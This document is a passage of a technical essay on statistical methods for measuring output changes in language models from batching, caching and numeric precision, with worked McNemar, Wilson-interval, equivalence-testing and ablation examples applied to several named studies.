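Batch size is a poor measure of the dose of rounding error, because a kernel changes its order of additions only at certain thresholds. The rounding explanation therefore predicts steps rather than a steady rise as batch size grows. Banterhearts describes a dose-response relationship in the repeat experiment that sent prompts as a list, where safety flips rose from five at a batch size of four to nine at a batch size of eight. But the share of answers whose text changed fell from 9.6 to 8.8 per cent in the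 same runs. A larger dose of rounding error should have changed more texts, so the four extra flips may well be due to chance.

### Predictions on record

Registering predictions in advance stops researchers from deciding what counts as success after they have seen the results. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026), a study of the Mamba-2 language model, shows how researchers can do this and still add ideas later. The researchers registered their interventions and main predictions before running them. They added two more experiments as dated amendments, also before running them, and labelled the controls they added during revision as *post hoc*.

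The researchers also repeated 102 of their experimental conditions on a second collection of text. A pattern involving line breaks accounted for 32 of these, and they ended up treating it as specific to the first collection.

Researchers registering a new version of Study D might commit to rejecting the kernel explanation if more than one of the 22 rows flips in batch-invariant mode while solo and batched logits match bit for bit. They might also require at least five of the 22 to flip with placebo kernels. If the survival rate is 40 per cent and the rows are independent, at least five would flip about 97 per cent of the time.

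### Predict, intervene, validate

Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, combines several of these safeguards in a procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate:

1. *Predict.* Derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism, register the criterion before generating any test data, and test it blind on models that played no part in forming the hypothesis.
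2. *Intervene.* Change the mechanism directly, with controls and graded doses, and report the size of the effect and any confounding factors.
3. *Validate.* Check whether the claim holds under new conditions without readjusting any settings.

Bugaud tried the procedure on Elman networks, which are simple recurrent networks. Some of them have internal dimensions that don't respond to the input. In blind predictions on 300 new networks, the method scored 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At the registered threshold, 97.8 per cent of its positive predictions were right and it found 92 per cent of the true cases. The interventions had the predicted effect in all 393 trials, and the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale.

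Perfect scores like these, and Study D's 0 of 55, raise the question of whether the test could have failed. Bugaud's tests could, since 13 of the 15 hypotheses under consideration missed their registered thresholds, whereas Study D's one main hypothesis passed.

By Bugaud's standard, Study D carried out the middle stage without a placebo or graded doses. A validation stage would keep the same prompts, scoring rules and thresholds but use a larger model or another type of GPU. The prediction stage would probably add the most, because working batch-invariant kernels produce no flips by design, but that design doesn't determine which new prompts will flip on a standard server. A researcher could measure the top-two margins in solo runs, list the prompts most likely to flip, and only then run the prompts in batches. If prompts with wide margins flipped as often as those with narrow margins, that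 would count against the rounding explanation, even if batch-invariant mode removed every flip.

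## How to count changed answers

The strength of a result like Study D's 22 flips against none depends on how the researcher chose the rows and what counts as a change.

### Pairing and McNemar's test

Each of the 55 rows ran in both modes, so it falls into one of four cells:

| | Flip in batch-invariant mode | No flip in batch-invariant mode |
|---|---|---|
| Flip in standard mode | 0 | 22 |
| No flip in standard mode | 0 | 33 |

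In 1947 the statistician Quinn McNemar pointed out that only the rows where two conditions disagree help decide which condition has the higher rate. The 33 rows that flipped in neither mode are not evidence for either one. The other 22 flipped in only one mode and are called *discordant*.

Suppose that the two modes were equally prone to flips. Each discordant row would then be as likely to have flipped only in batch-invariant mode as only in standard mode, like the toss of a fair coin. With n discordant rows, the chance that exactly k of them flipped only in batch-invariant mode is

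f(k) = C(n, k) × 0.5ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k rows out of n. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, define the exact one-sided p-value as the sum of f(k) from zero up to the smaller of the two discordant counts. Doubling it gives the two-sided value, which allows for a result just as lopsided in the other direction. In Study D the smaller count is zero, so the sum has only one term:

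p = 2 × 0.5²² ≈ 0.00000048, or 4.8 in 10 million.

For text changes, with 25 rows against none, Banterhearts gets 6 in 100 million.

The exact test needs at least six discordant rows to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. Five rows on the same side give p = 0.0625, while six give 0.031. Fagerland and colleagues think the test is too conservative. Across 9,595 scenarios with no real difference, its false-positive rate averaged 2 per cent, although the threshold allows 5. They prefer a *mid-p* version, which subtracts the probability of the observed count from the two-sided p-value and gives 0.031 for five rows on the same side.

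Pairing also makes error bars narrower. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right about half the time and an optimised version that changes 10 per cent of the scores. Treating the two runs as separate samples of N questions gives a variance of 0.5/N for the difference in accuracy. Because both runs use the same questions, the correct variance is only 0.1/N, so the unpaired error bars are 2.2 times too wide.

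### What the p-value means here

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real difference. Coin tosses vary from run to run, but Study D used greedy decoding, so if each execution path is repeatable, a rerun would give 22 and zero again. The p-value therefore isn't the chance of a different result on a rerun.

Kübler and colleagues treat the model as a fixed function and the questions as random draws from a larger pool. Under this assumption, the p-value describes how the counts might have varied with other questions. But Kadadekar chose rows whose answers had already flipped, so the larger pool is hypothetical.

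If a row's flip is repeatable, no statistics are needed to show that the kernels made a difference to that row. The p-value matters for generalising to other rows, but even there it is only evidence against the hypothesis that the two modes flip equally often. Few people would have expected that hypothesis to be true, because working batch-invariant kernels can't produce flips. The p-value also doesn't test the placebo explanation, which is that any new path might have removed the flips.

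The coin calculation also assumes that the rows are independent, but several of the 22 flips may come from one prompt. The p-value changes greatly with the choice of independent unit:

| Independent unit | Number of units | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Row | 22 | 0.0000005 |
| Prompt, if the flips came from eight prompts | 8 | 0.008 |
| Model | 3 | 0.25 |

All three models flipped their answers more often in standard mode, but a two-sided sign test on three models cannot give a p-value below 0.25. Study D is therefore weak evidence about models in general, however many rows each model contributes.

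Repeated prompts make error bars too narrow for the same reason. If each prompt appears in a data set nine times and always gives the same result, the real sample is a ninth of its apparent size and the true standard error is three times the calculated one. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, reports that accounting for repeated items can more than triple the standard error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas that handle pairing and repetition together.

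*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) instead repeatedly resamples whole questions, each with all its paraphrases, and measures how much the result varies. This works well for most rates but fails when no answers have flipped. If none of 55 rows has flipped, no resample can contain a flip, so the method would give an error of exactly zero.

### Zero out of 55 and zero out of 22

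A *Wilson interval* avoids this problem. It contains every true rate r that lies close enough to the observed rate, where "close enough" for 95 per cent confidence means within 1.96 standard errors. If none of n rows flipped, the observed rate is zero and the condition is

r ≤ 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

Squaring both sides and solving for r gives

r ≤ 3.84 / (n + 3.84)

For 55 rows the upper limit is 6.5 per cent, which is the figure that Banterhearts reports.

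That limit has the wrong denominator for the claim that batch-invariant kernels remove flips, because 33 of the 55 rows had no flips to remove. Adding 945 more rows that never flip in either mode would lower the limit to 0.4 per cent without testing the claim any further. Only 22 rows had flips to remove, and with n = 22 the limit is 14.9 per cent, so the data are compatible with a setting that leaves about one flip in seven.

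Other claims about Study D need other denominators:

| Claim about batch-invariant mode | Rows that test it | Upper limit on failures |
|---|---|---|
| It removes label flips | 22 | 14.9% |
| It removes text changes | 25 | 13.3% |
| It removes label flips on jailbreak prompts | 4 | 49% |
| It doesn't add label flips of its own | 33 | 10.4% |

On jailbreak prompts, the counts alone can't rule out a setting that misses almost half the flips. All these limits also assume that the rows are independent. If the 22 flips came from eight prompts, the first limit would be 32 per cent.

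An engineer may still have good reason to expect that no flips will remain, but that reason comes from knowledge of the software rather than from these counts.

### Rows chosen because they had flipped

Suppose that a test set has 10,000 rows. In 9,900 of them the margins are so wide that they never flip. The other 100 have narrow margins, and each flips on any given GPU with a probability of 40 per cent. A researcher runs everything on one GPU, finds 40 flips, and takes those 40 rows to a second GPU:

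| Rows | Flips on first GPU | Flips on second GPU |
|---|---|---|
| The 40 chosen rows | 40 | 16 |
| The other 60 narrow rows | 0 | 24 |
| The 9,900 wide rows | 0 | 0 |
| All rows | 40 | 40 |

The researcher sees only the first line, where flips fall from 40 to 16, even though the second GPU is just as prone to flips as the first. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. The chosen rows flipped partly because they were fragile and partly by chance, and the chance part doesn't carry over to the second GPU. In a deterministic system, chance here means how one execution path happens to round, so rerunning the rows on the first GPU would reproduce all 40 flips.

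Of the 40 chosen rows, 16 flip again. That is 40 per cent, a hundred times the true overall rate of 0.4 per cent. The overall rate cannot be calculated from the chosen rows alone, because they leave out the 9,900 stable rows and the 24 new flips.

The same thing probably happened when Kadadekar moved from a laptop to an H100 and only 22 of the 55 rows (40 per cent) flipped again, so the fall isn't evidence that the H100 is more stable. The 40 per cent rate doesn't apply to flipped rows in general, because it averages two quite different groups. According to Banterhearts, half of the 44 safety rows flipped again, but none of the 11 MMLU rows did. If each MMLU row had also had an even chance of flipping, that would happen only about once in 2,000 tries. Among the safety rows, the direction of the original flip made no difference, since 13 of the 26 that had become less safe flipped again, as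 did nine of the 18 that had become safer.

Choosing fragile rows is still a good way to compare two conditions. Kübler and colleagues show that removing the rows on which two models agree leaves the power of the test unchanged, because the difference in accuracy grows as the sample shrinks. They recommend leaving out questions unlikely to flip, and cut the MMLU-Pro benchmark by almost half while keeping most of the flips. But to estimate how common flips are, a researcher needs either a random sample or a count of each kind of row in the full set, to weight the results.

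### Equal scores with different answers

Du and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-3B on 100 school mathematics problems in BF16 and in FP16. It scored 27 per cent in BF16 and 28 per cent in FP16, which looks like a change in one answer. The full table is

| | Right in FP16 | Wrong in FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| Right in BF16 | 18 | 9 |
| Wrong in BF16 | 10 | 63 |

Nineteen problems changed between right and wrong, and the changes almost cancelled out. How often this happens depends on the model and the prompt format. For Llama-3.2-3B, which scored 66 per cent with its usual chat template, only 2 per cent of problems changed between right and wrong.

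McNemar's test on 9 against 10 gives p = 1, although nearly a fifth of the results changed. This is correct, because the test compares the number of flips in each direction, and 19 flips can't be split more evenly. But p = 1 is not evidence that the number format makes no difference.

Kadadekar's test gave a tiny p-value because he applied it to a different outcome, namely whether a row's label changed in either direction between the solo and batched runs. The scores that Banterhearts published also allow a test of direction. In standard mode, batching raised the scores of 14 rows and lowered those of eight, which gives p = 0.29. The 22 flips are therefore strong evidence that standard mode is less stable than batch-invariant mode, but almost no evidence that batching tends to move scores in one particular direction.

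Kübler and colleagues measure both the share of answers that flip and the share of those flips that are for the worse. A model has degraded only if more than half of the flips are for the worse. They object to measuring damage by the number of flips alone, because flips also appear after changes that are lossless in theory. In a mechanism ablation, those flips are the effect under study, so the total number matters even when equally many are for the better and for the worse.

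### What a null result can rule out

Study C, described in Banterhearts' *Technical Report 143* (2026), looked for an effect of neighbouring requests and found none overall. Three models answered 468 safety prompts alone and then alongside seven other requests. These were harmless requests, jailbreak attempts, a mixture, or prompts that models usually refuse. None of the 21 McNemar tests on single models reached significance, but 19 of them had five or fewer flips (discordant rows), so they couldn't have reached p < 0.05 even if every flip had gone the same way.

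Pooling the three models gives more flips to work with:

| Neighbouring requests | Flips to less safe | Flips to safer | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 8 | 1 | 0.039 |
| Jailbreak attempts | 9 | 1 | 0.021 |
| Mixture | 11 | 1 | 0.006 |
| Usually refused | 8 | 3 | 0.227 |

These figures are McNemar's test again with three times as many rows, although Banterhearts presents them as a separate finding about the direction of flips. They suggest that the refusal rate fell slightly in batches. The evidence is weaker than the p-values imply because Banterhearts added the analysis after seeing the data, and only the mixture passes a strict correction for running four tests. All four comparisons also use the same solo answers, so a single prompt with an unusual solo answer could appear in every line.

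Harmless neighbours had almost the same effect as jailbreaks, so these results are not evidence that the neighbours' content matters. Between those two conditions, four answers flipped one way and three the other.

A study's *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true effect that it would probably find, usually with a probability of 80 per cent at a threshold of 0.05. Study C had 1,404 answers per condition and a refusal rate of about 73.7 per cent, and the standard formula gives Banterhearts' figure:

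2.8 × √(2 × 0.737 × 0.263 / 1,404) ≈ 0.047, or 4.7 percentage points

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the threshold, and 0.84, for the 80 per cent. However, this formula is for two separate sets of prompts, and Study C used the same prompts in every condition. With about 10 discordant rows, the paired version is roughly

2.8 × √(10) / 1,404 ≈ 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points

On this count the study was about seven times as sensitive as Kadadekar and Banterhearts believed.

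The study was also less sensitive because the researchers could confirm shared batches in only 22.1 per cent of the cases they checked. If the remaining requests ran alone, a 10-point effect in real batches would show up as a 2.2-point effect in the data. Banterhearts calculates that the study could reliably detect only effects of about 21 points or more in real batches. With the paired formula, that threshold is about 3 points. Some of the unconfirmed requests probably did share a batch, which would lower both thresholds.

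Failing to find a difference doesn't show that two conditions are equivalent. For this reason, Kaplan (2026) uses *equivalence testing* in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*. The researcher first sets a lower and an upper bound at the largest difference in each direction that would be too small to matter. Two one-sided tests (TOST) then check whether the data exclude a difference below the lower bound and one above the upper bound. With a threshold of 0.05, both tests pass exactly when the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies inside the bounds.

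Kaplan had a language model rate answers from 1 to 7 and set the bounds at ±0.3 points before the run. With 220 prompts, his margin of error was ±0.11. Reducing it to ±0.05 would take about 1,100 prompts, because the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts.

Study C used equivalence bounds of ±3 percentage points. With mixed neighbours, the safety score was 0.78 points lower than for solo requests, with an interval from −1.20 to −0.37. The interval lies inside the bounds, so the conditions count as equivalent, but it also excludes zero, so there is a small difference between them. Whether that difference is negligible depends on the bounds. Three points would allow a net change in 42 of the 1,404 answers, which is loose for a study of rare flips. With bounds of ±1, the mixed condition would have failed the equivalence test.

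The method can also go wrong when no results change. Two of the models gave identical results on all 485 capability questions with and without jailbreak neighbours. The variance was therefore zero, and Banterhearts' software returned p = 0.5 and "not equivalent". A Wilson limit works better here because it gives an upper bound of 0.8 per cent on the rate of change.

Du and colleagues tested whether a partial fix for precision flips lowered accuracy by 5 points or more. TinyLlama passed, but it had solved only 2.3 per cent of the problems without the fix, so its accuracy could not have fallen by 5 points. They acknowledge this and rely on Qwen2.5-3B, which scored 11.7 per cent without the fix and 11.0 per cent with it on 600 problems. Their interval for the difference, −4.3 to +2.9 points, matches the formula for separate samples. The fix made 34 right answers wrong and 30 wrong answers right,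 and a paired interval based on those counts would be narrower, about −3.3 to +1.9 points.

### Bits, logits, text, results and labels

A researcher can look for changes at several levels, from the raw numbers to a judgement about the whole answer:

| Measure | What counts as a change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bits | Any difference in the computed numbers | Most differences have no visible effect |
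| Logits | The size of the shift in scores | Needs access to the model's internals and the same preceding text |
| Text | Any different token | A comma counts as much as a wrong digit |
| Task result | A right answer becomes wrong, or the reverse | Ignores everything except the final result |
| Label | A scorer puts the answer in another category | The scorer makes mistakes |

The rate of change at one level, such as the text, can't be converted into the rate at another, such as test results. When Du and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-3B on 164 programming problems in BF16 and FP16, the text matched on 26.2 per cent of problems, but the programs passed or failed the same tests on 97.6 per cent. About 30 texts changed for every changed result. On the mathematics problems, 82 per cent of texts and 19 per cent of results changed, a ratio of about four to one.

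For a claim about the mechanism, the best measures are bits and logits. With these, every prompt provides evidence, even if its margin is too wide for the answer to flip, so the researcher doesn't need to select prompts with narrow margins. Logits also show whether the disturbance was large enough to overcome the margin. For a claim about users, only the results and labels matter, and these change so rarely that the researcher needs many more prompts.

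Text lies between the two and is easy to compare exactly, but a difference in text is a poor measure of how much worse an answer has become. Kaplan found that a model's certainty about a token predicts how likely an optimisation is to change it, but barely predicts how much the change affects the quality of the answer.

Labels need the most care, since 46 of the 63 rows in Study A were scoring errors. Kadadekar's rule-based scorer gave identical texts identical labels, but a language model judge may not. When Kaplan had Claude Sonnet 5 rate a fifth of the answers twice, it gave the same score 86 per cent of the time. With a judge like that, labels would still flip in batch-invariant mode even if every text were identical, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the kernels weren't responsible. Rating each distinct text once and reusing the score would prevent this.

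## When one switch changes several things

An intervention is *confounded* if it changes more than one possible cause of the behaviour. The vLLM setting in Kadadekar's Study D is an obvious example, because it replaced several kernels. Switching from FP16 to FP32 is easier to misread because it looks like one change. In both cases, a researcher who sees the behaviour disappear knows that at least one of the changes mattered, but not which.

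### Four runs for two factors

In the earlier worked example, which kept three significant digits, the token flipped with the batch size. Suppose an engineer installs a new kernel that always adds in the same order and keeps five digits. The flip disappears, but the engineer can't tell whether the fixed order or the extra digits removed it.

A *two-by-two factorial design* runs every combination of the two factors:

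| | Three digits | Five digits |
|---|---|---|
| Order depends on the batch | Token flips | No flip |
| Order is fixed | No flip | No flip |

The engineer's before-and-after comparison covers only the top left and bottom right cells. The other two cells show that either change alone would have been enough.

Statisticians measure how far the effect of one factor depends on the other with the *interaction*. If y is the flip rate in a cell, then

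interaction = [y(varying, 3) − y(fixed, 3)] − [y(varying, 5) − y(fixed, 5)]

which here is (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1. The order of additions has its full effect in the coarse format and none in the finer one. With an interaction this large, it makes no sense to ask what share of the flip comes from the order and what share from the format, because the flip needs both.

Testing every combination doubles the number of server versions with each added factor. Four kernels need 16 versions, and ten need 1,024. Restoring ten kernels one at a time takes only 11 versions, but it misses any flip that occurs only when two standard kernels are restored together.

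### A model with and without its cache

In exact arithmetic, a KV cache doesn't change the output. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) explains that each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the keys and values for a passage don't depend on anything that comes later, and a stored copy equals a recomputed one. In practice, rounding shifts the logits slightly, as the paper acknowledges.

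*The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) makes a much stronger claim, that answers generated with the cache on and with it off differed in all 31,500 pairs tested. Chodavarapu and Xu ran LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Gemma-2-2B in FP16 on 700 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Each model answered every problem both ways; with the cache off, the software recomputes the whole text for each new token. They used greedy decoding and two kinds of random sampling, with five seeds for each and answers of up to 128 tokens.

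They also measured the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the two sets of next-token probabilities. For probabilities P and Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) · ln(P(v)/Q(v))

summed over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero when P and Q are the same and grows as Q gives less probability to the tokens that P favours. If P gives two tokens 50.1 and 49.9 per cent and Q swaps them, the greedy choice flips but the KL is only 0.000008. If P is certain of one token and Q spreads its probability evenly over LLaMA-2's 32,000 tokens, the KL is ln 32,000, or about 10.4.

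Chodavarapu and Xu found that the average KL divergence between cached and uncached predictions ranged from 10.68 for LLaMA-2 to 12.83 for Gemma. These averages are larger than the divergence between a completely certain prediction and a uniform guess over the model's vocabulary. They link Gemma's higher figure to its architecture, but its vocabulary size would also explain it, since Gemma-2 has 256,000 tokens and the divergence between a certain prediction and a uniform guess over that many is about 12.5.

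To find the cause, they repeated the comparison in FP32. No tokens flipped, and the KL divergence fell to about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. They concluded that the non-associativity of FP16 addition was the only cause, and that FP32 had reduced the divergence by more than eight orders of magnitude.

### What FP32 changes

FP32 addition isn't associative either, so the cached and uncached paths, which add in different orders, still give different results. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Model.generate use_cache=True generates different results than use_cache=False*, a user switched to FP32 and concluded that the number format was the cause, but the logit was still −3.3531 with the cache and −3.3530 without it. The switch makes each rounding error smaller but doesn't change the order of additions in either path. The test therefore supports the claim that the flips need coarse rounding, but it doesn't isolate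 the effect of the order of additions or rule out other contributing factors.

Several other explanations also predict that FP32 will stop the flips:

| What else FP32 changes | What could have caused the flips instead |
|---|---|
| Every stored result keeps more digits | Rounding when results are stored, whatever the order of additions |
| The format covers a wider range | Overflow, since FP16 can't hold numbers above 65,504 |
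| The software can't use attention kernels written only for 16-bit formats | A fault or shortcut in one of those kernels |

Some models can overflow. In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had to skip one FP16 comparison on Qwen2.5-1.5B because the plain version of attention produced infinite or undefined numbers at every position. The same attention code worked in BF16 and FP32.

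Chodavarapu and Xu's own measurements of rounding error suggest storage as a cause as much as the order of addition. The average relative error of a sum was 0.036 per cent for all three models, with texts of both 16 and 128 tokens. Gemma's attention heads have 256 dimensions and the other two models' have 128, so the error can't depend much on head size, although Chodavarapu and Xu infer that head size determines it. The error is about what one or two roundings to FP16 would produce.

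### Lorup's two-by-two

Lorup (2026), in *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*, crossed the two factors properly. His model, a 14-billion-parameter derivative of Qwen2.5, writes three lines of reasoning, merges them and then answers. He stopped it at the start of the merge and compared building the cache for the text so far one token at a time, as in normal generation, with building it in a single pass. Both conditions used the same software after that point.

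The questions came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems. In his first attempt, the model generated the text up to the merge separately in each number format. Only one of the 200 texts was identical in both formats, so comparing the formats would also have meant comparing different prompts. He therefore used the 200 texts from the BF16 run in all four cells.

| Comparison of the two caches | BF16 | FP32 |
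|---|---|---|
| Caches with identical bits | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Median relative difference between caches | 1.2% | 0.0004% |
| Median of the largest logit difference | 0.44 | 0.0001 |
| Different continuations | 166 | 0 |
| Different answers | 49 | 0 |
| Changes between right and wrong | 20 | 0 |

He also built each cache twice, and the repeats matched exactly in both formats. This control, which Study D lacked, rules out run-to-run variation.

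The way the software builds the cache interacts with precision. It changes the numbers in both formats but changes the text only in BF16. Lorup says that precision *moderates* the effect but does not name a cause, because changing the precision alters all the arithmetic in both the cache and the continuation. The order of additions, the choice of kernel and the cache software are all still possible causes.

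To isolate the effect of addition order, a researcher would keep the 16-bit format and build the cache both ways with kernels that add in the same order each time. If the differences vanished, 16-bit storage alone could not explain them. According to Lorup, Nils Matteson ran a similar test in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026). Reprocessing a text instead of resuming from its cache had changed Matteson's measurements, and with vLLM's batch-invariant kernels every stored value became identical.

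Such a test also needs a manipulation check. When Lorup tried the batch-invariant setting in vLLM 0.24.0 with the public Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, three of ten prompts produced different tokens when run alone than when run in a pair, even though the model is on vLLM's tested list.

### Two FP16 baselines

The claim of eight orders of magnitude comes from dividing a KL of about 10 by the FP32 value. But Chodavarapu and Xu's table for the FP32 test contains a separate FP16 baseline, and it is about a hundred times smaller than the figure from the main experiment:

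| Run | Mean KL | Changed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, FP16, 128 tokens | 10.7 to 12.8 | Every pair of answers diverges |
| FP32 test, FP16 baseline, 32 tokens | 0.112 to 0.122 | 1.03 to 1.15% |
| FP32 test, FP32, 32 tokens | 0.000000025 to 0.000000028 | None |

When only the number format changes, the reduction is between 4.0 and 4.9 million-fold, depending on the model, or between six and seven orders of magnitude. The larger figure compares the first line with the third, so it reflects a change in the experiment as well as in the number format.

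Even the smaller figure is uncertain, because the FP32 value may be mostly measurement error. A KL between two nearly equal distributions is a tiny remainder left after much larger terms cancel, and those terms carry rounding errors of their own. Yang and colleagues compared cached decoding of Qwen2.5-1.5B with a full pass over the same text and computed the KL again in 64-bit arithmetic:

| Format of the model | True KL | Top token differs | Error of PyTorch's usual KL function |
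|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.000000000081 | 0% | −2,304% |
| FP16 | 0.000018 | 0.34% | −684% |
| BF16 | 0.0011 | 1.90% | −19% |

An error below −100 per cent means the function returned a negative number, which a KL can never be. In this experiment PyTorch computed the KL in the same format as the model, so switching the model to FP32 also changed the precision of the KL calculation. If Chodavarapu and Xu's values near 0.000000025 are noise of this kind, the true reduction is larger than 4 or 5 million-fold, but how much larger can't be determined from their data. Three quite different models have almost the same FP32 value, which is suspicious.

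Batch size can also distort the measurement. Yang and colleagues compared a model with its 8-bit copy using PyTorch's KL function in FP16 with default averaging. They found that the reported KL ranged from zero to 58 per cent of the true value, depending on how many positions they passed to the function in one call. Someone studying batch effects could therefore measure one even if the model's output had not changed.

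The gap between the two FP16 baselines matters more than the exact reduction. The models, benchmark and format are the same, yet in one experiment every text diverges and in the other about one token in a hundred changes. (The small percentages must be shares of tokens, not of the 600 problems, because seven problems in 600 would be 1.17 per cent and six would be 1.00.)

The length of the answers can't explain the gap. If each token has a 1.15 per cent chance of flipping, independently of the others, 77 per cent of 128-token answers should contain a flip. About 160 of the 700 problems should therefore have identical answers, but none did. The median first flip should also come after about 60 tokens, but Chodavarapu and Xu report a median position of zero, the start of the answer. The KL was high from the beginning and stayed high.

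Part of the gap probably comes from comparing different texts. Once two answers have diverged, each path predicts the next token of its own text, and two confident predictions about different texts can easily have a KL of 10 without any rounding. The FP16 baseline is consistent with this. Dividing its mean KL by its flip rate gives 9.8 for LLaMA-2, 10.7 for Mistral and 10.9 for Gemma, as one would expect if about 1 per cent of the steps had a KL near 10 and the rest had almost none. That would explain the large KL in the main experiment, but not why the texts diverged so early.

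### Rounding, or a fault in one of the loops

Other researchers find much later divergence, even in BF16, which rounds eight times more coarsely than FP16. In Lorup's experiment, the first difference came a median of 88 tokens after the merge began, and never at the first token. *FlashSVD v1.5* (2026) compares BF16 with a cache to FP32 without one. This changes both precision and caching, so it should be a harsher test. The first token matched on all 20 prompts, and 14 of the 20 answers matched for all 64 tokens.

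The differences inside the models also look too large for rounding error to explain. Chodavarapu and Xu compared hidden states from the two paths using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. At decoding step 1, it was 0.49 after LLaMA-2's first layer and 0.015 after Mistral's. A rounding error of 0.036 per cent can't make two vectors unrelated within one layer. Different input tokens could, and if more than half the answers had already diverged at step zero, many of these comparisons were between different tokens. In *RelayCaching* (2026), caches built during generation stayed close to caches built in a single pass, and the similarity of their value vectors approached zero only when random tokens replaced the text.

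The cached runs were also more accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and decoding method, and Chodavarapu and Xu take this as evidence that the divergence is systematic. The scores are all very low, which they attribute to the prompt format and the 128-token limit, but some of the gaps are wide. With greedy decoding, Mistral solved 6.6 per cent of the problems with the cache and 2.0 per cent without it.

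The paper's significance tests use 3,500 pairs for each combination. Greedy decoding does not depend on the seed, so the 3,500 greedy pairs are 700 problems counted five times. Mistral's result is still significant after correcting for this. The counts become about 46 problems against 14, and McNemar's test gives p below 0.0001 even if no problem appears in both groups. For LLaMA-2 the counts are about 23 against 14, and whether that difference is significant depends on how many problems appear in both groups.

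There is no reason to expect rounding to favour the cached path. In Lorup's BF16 runs, the model got 93 answers right with the cache built token by token and 95 with the cache built in one pass. When one path gets three times as many problems right as the other, a fault in the worse path is a more likely explanation than rounding.

Bugs of this kind are common in the software that Chodavarapu and Xu used, Hugging Face's Transformers library, and they occur on both sides of the switch:

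- In edmond, in *use_cache=False changes behavior*, a user reports that the model gave the right output only with the cache off, and that the developers were already working on a fix.
- A code change proposed by Charly21r addresses the reverse problem in Gemma 4, where turning the cache off corrupted the attention calculation and produced garbage logits.
- In the forum thread *Significant generation degradation and repetition loops when enabling KV-cache for Qwen3-VL*, a user had written the generation loop by hand and forgot to pass the attention mask, which marks the tokens the model may look at, after the first step.

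These cases show that "cache on" and "cache off" can differ in much more than the order of additions, so experimenters need to check for other differences. None of these cases is evidence of a bug in Chodavarapu and Xu's code.

The FP32 test can't check this, because its FP16 baseline doesn't reproduce the large effect. A fault confined to the main experiment's loop would have been absent from both the FP16 and FP32 runs. Running the main loop in FP32 would separate the explanations. If rounding is responsible, nearly all the answers should now match, whereas a missing mask or a wrong position would still make them diverge at the start. A quicker check is to feed both loops the same text and compare the logits. For Qwen2.5-1.5B in FP16, Yang and colleagues' figures suggest a KL near 0.00002 when the code is right, and anything near 10 would mean a fault.

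The study gives reasonable evidence that coarse arithmetic flips about 1 per cent of tokens. Its headline results, the 100 per cent divergence and the KL above 10, probably have another cause as well.

### Locating a cause by elimination

Chodavarapu and Xu also tried to find where in the model the divergence resides. A transformer's layers pass their results along a *residual stream*, the running hidden state to which each layer adds its output. For the 600 problems with the highest KL, they took the hidden states from the cached run and inserted them into the uncached run at decoding step zero, first in one layer at a time and then in all layers together. They measured success as

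recovery = (KL before patching − KL after patching) / KL before patching

so that 100 per cent would mean full agreement. The median for single layers was −0.019 per cent. Patching every layer made matters slightly worse, with averages of −5.34 per cent for LLaMA-2, −2.56 for Mistral and −2.88 for Gemma. They inferred that the cause must lie in the KV cache, since it wasn't in the residual stream.

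They acknowledge that this step is only an argument by elimination and that patching the cache directly would be better evidence. They name that as the most important next experiment.

A more basic problem is that the patch should give 100 per cent recovery at the step where it is applied, wherever the cause lies. The logits depend only on the last layer's hidden state at the current position, so copying that state from the cached run should reproduce the cached logits exactly. An overall recovery below zero means either that the patch didn't work as intended or that later steps dominate the average. The second is quite possible, because the runs lasted 32 steps. The uncached path recomputes everything from the text at each step, so the patched values are lost after one token, and the patch could affect the rest of the answer only by changing the first token.

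On that reading, the patch would have failed even if the divergence had come from the residual stream, so we can infer little about the cache from its failure. Reporting the recovery at step zero separately would have served as a manipulation check. Lorup and Du and colleagues have since swapped caches directly, and their results suggest that the cache carries some or all of the difference, but don't identify the operation that created it.

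### Replacing an activation

Interpretability researchers face a similar confound whenever they disable part of a network. An *activation* is a number or list of numbers that a component, such as an attention head, passes on during a run. Later layers need an input, so researchers can't just delete the activation. They have to replace it with another value, which has effects of its own.

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two effects of ablating a component. *Deletion* is the loss of the component's information about this particular prompt. *Spoofing* is the harm done by the replacement, which may make the network process the prompt as if it were a different one, or may combine with the remaining activations in a way that never occurred in training. A measured drop in performance includes both effects, but only deletion reflects how much the network needs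 the component's information.

They compare these replacements, among others:

| Method | Replacement value |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero |
| Mean ablation | The component's average over many prompts |
| Resample ablation | Its value on another prompt drawn at random |
| Counterfactual ablation | Its value on a matched prompt without the relevant information |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that does the least damage on average |

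A small example shows how much the methods' results can differ. Suppose a component outputs 9 on half of all prompts and 11 on the other half, the network passes this value straight to its output, and the damage is the squared error.

- With zero, the damage is 81 or 121, an average of 101.
- With the mean, 10, it is always 1.
- With a value from a random prompt, it is 0 half the time and 4 half the time, an average of 2.
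- The best constant is also 10, so optimal ablation gives 1.

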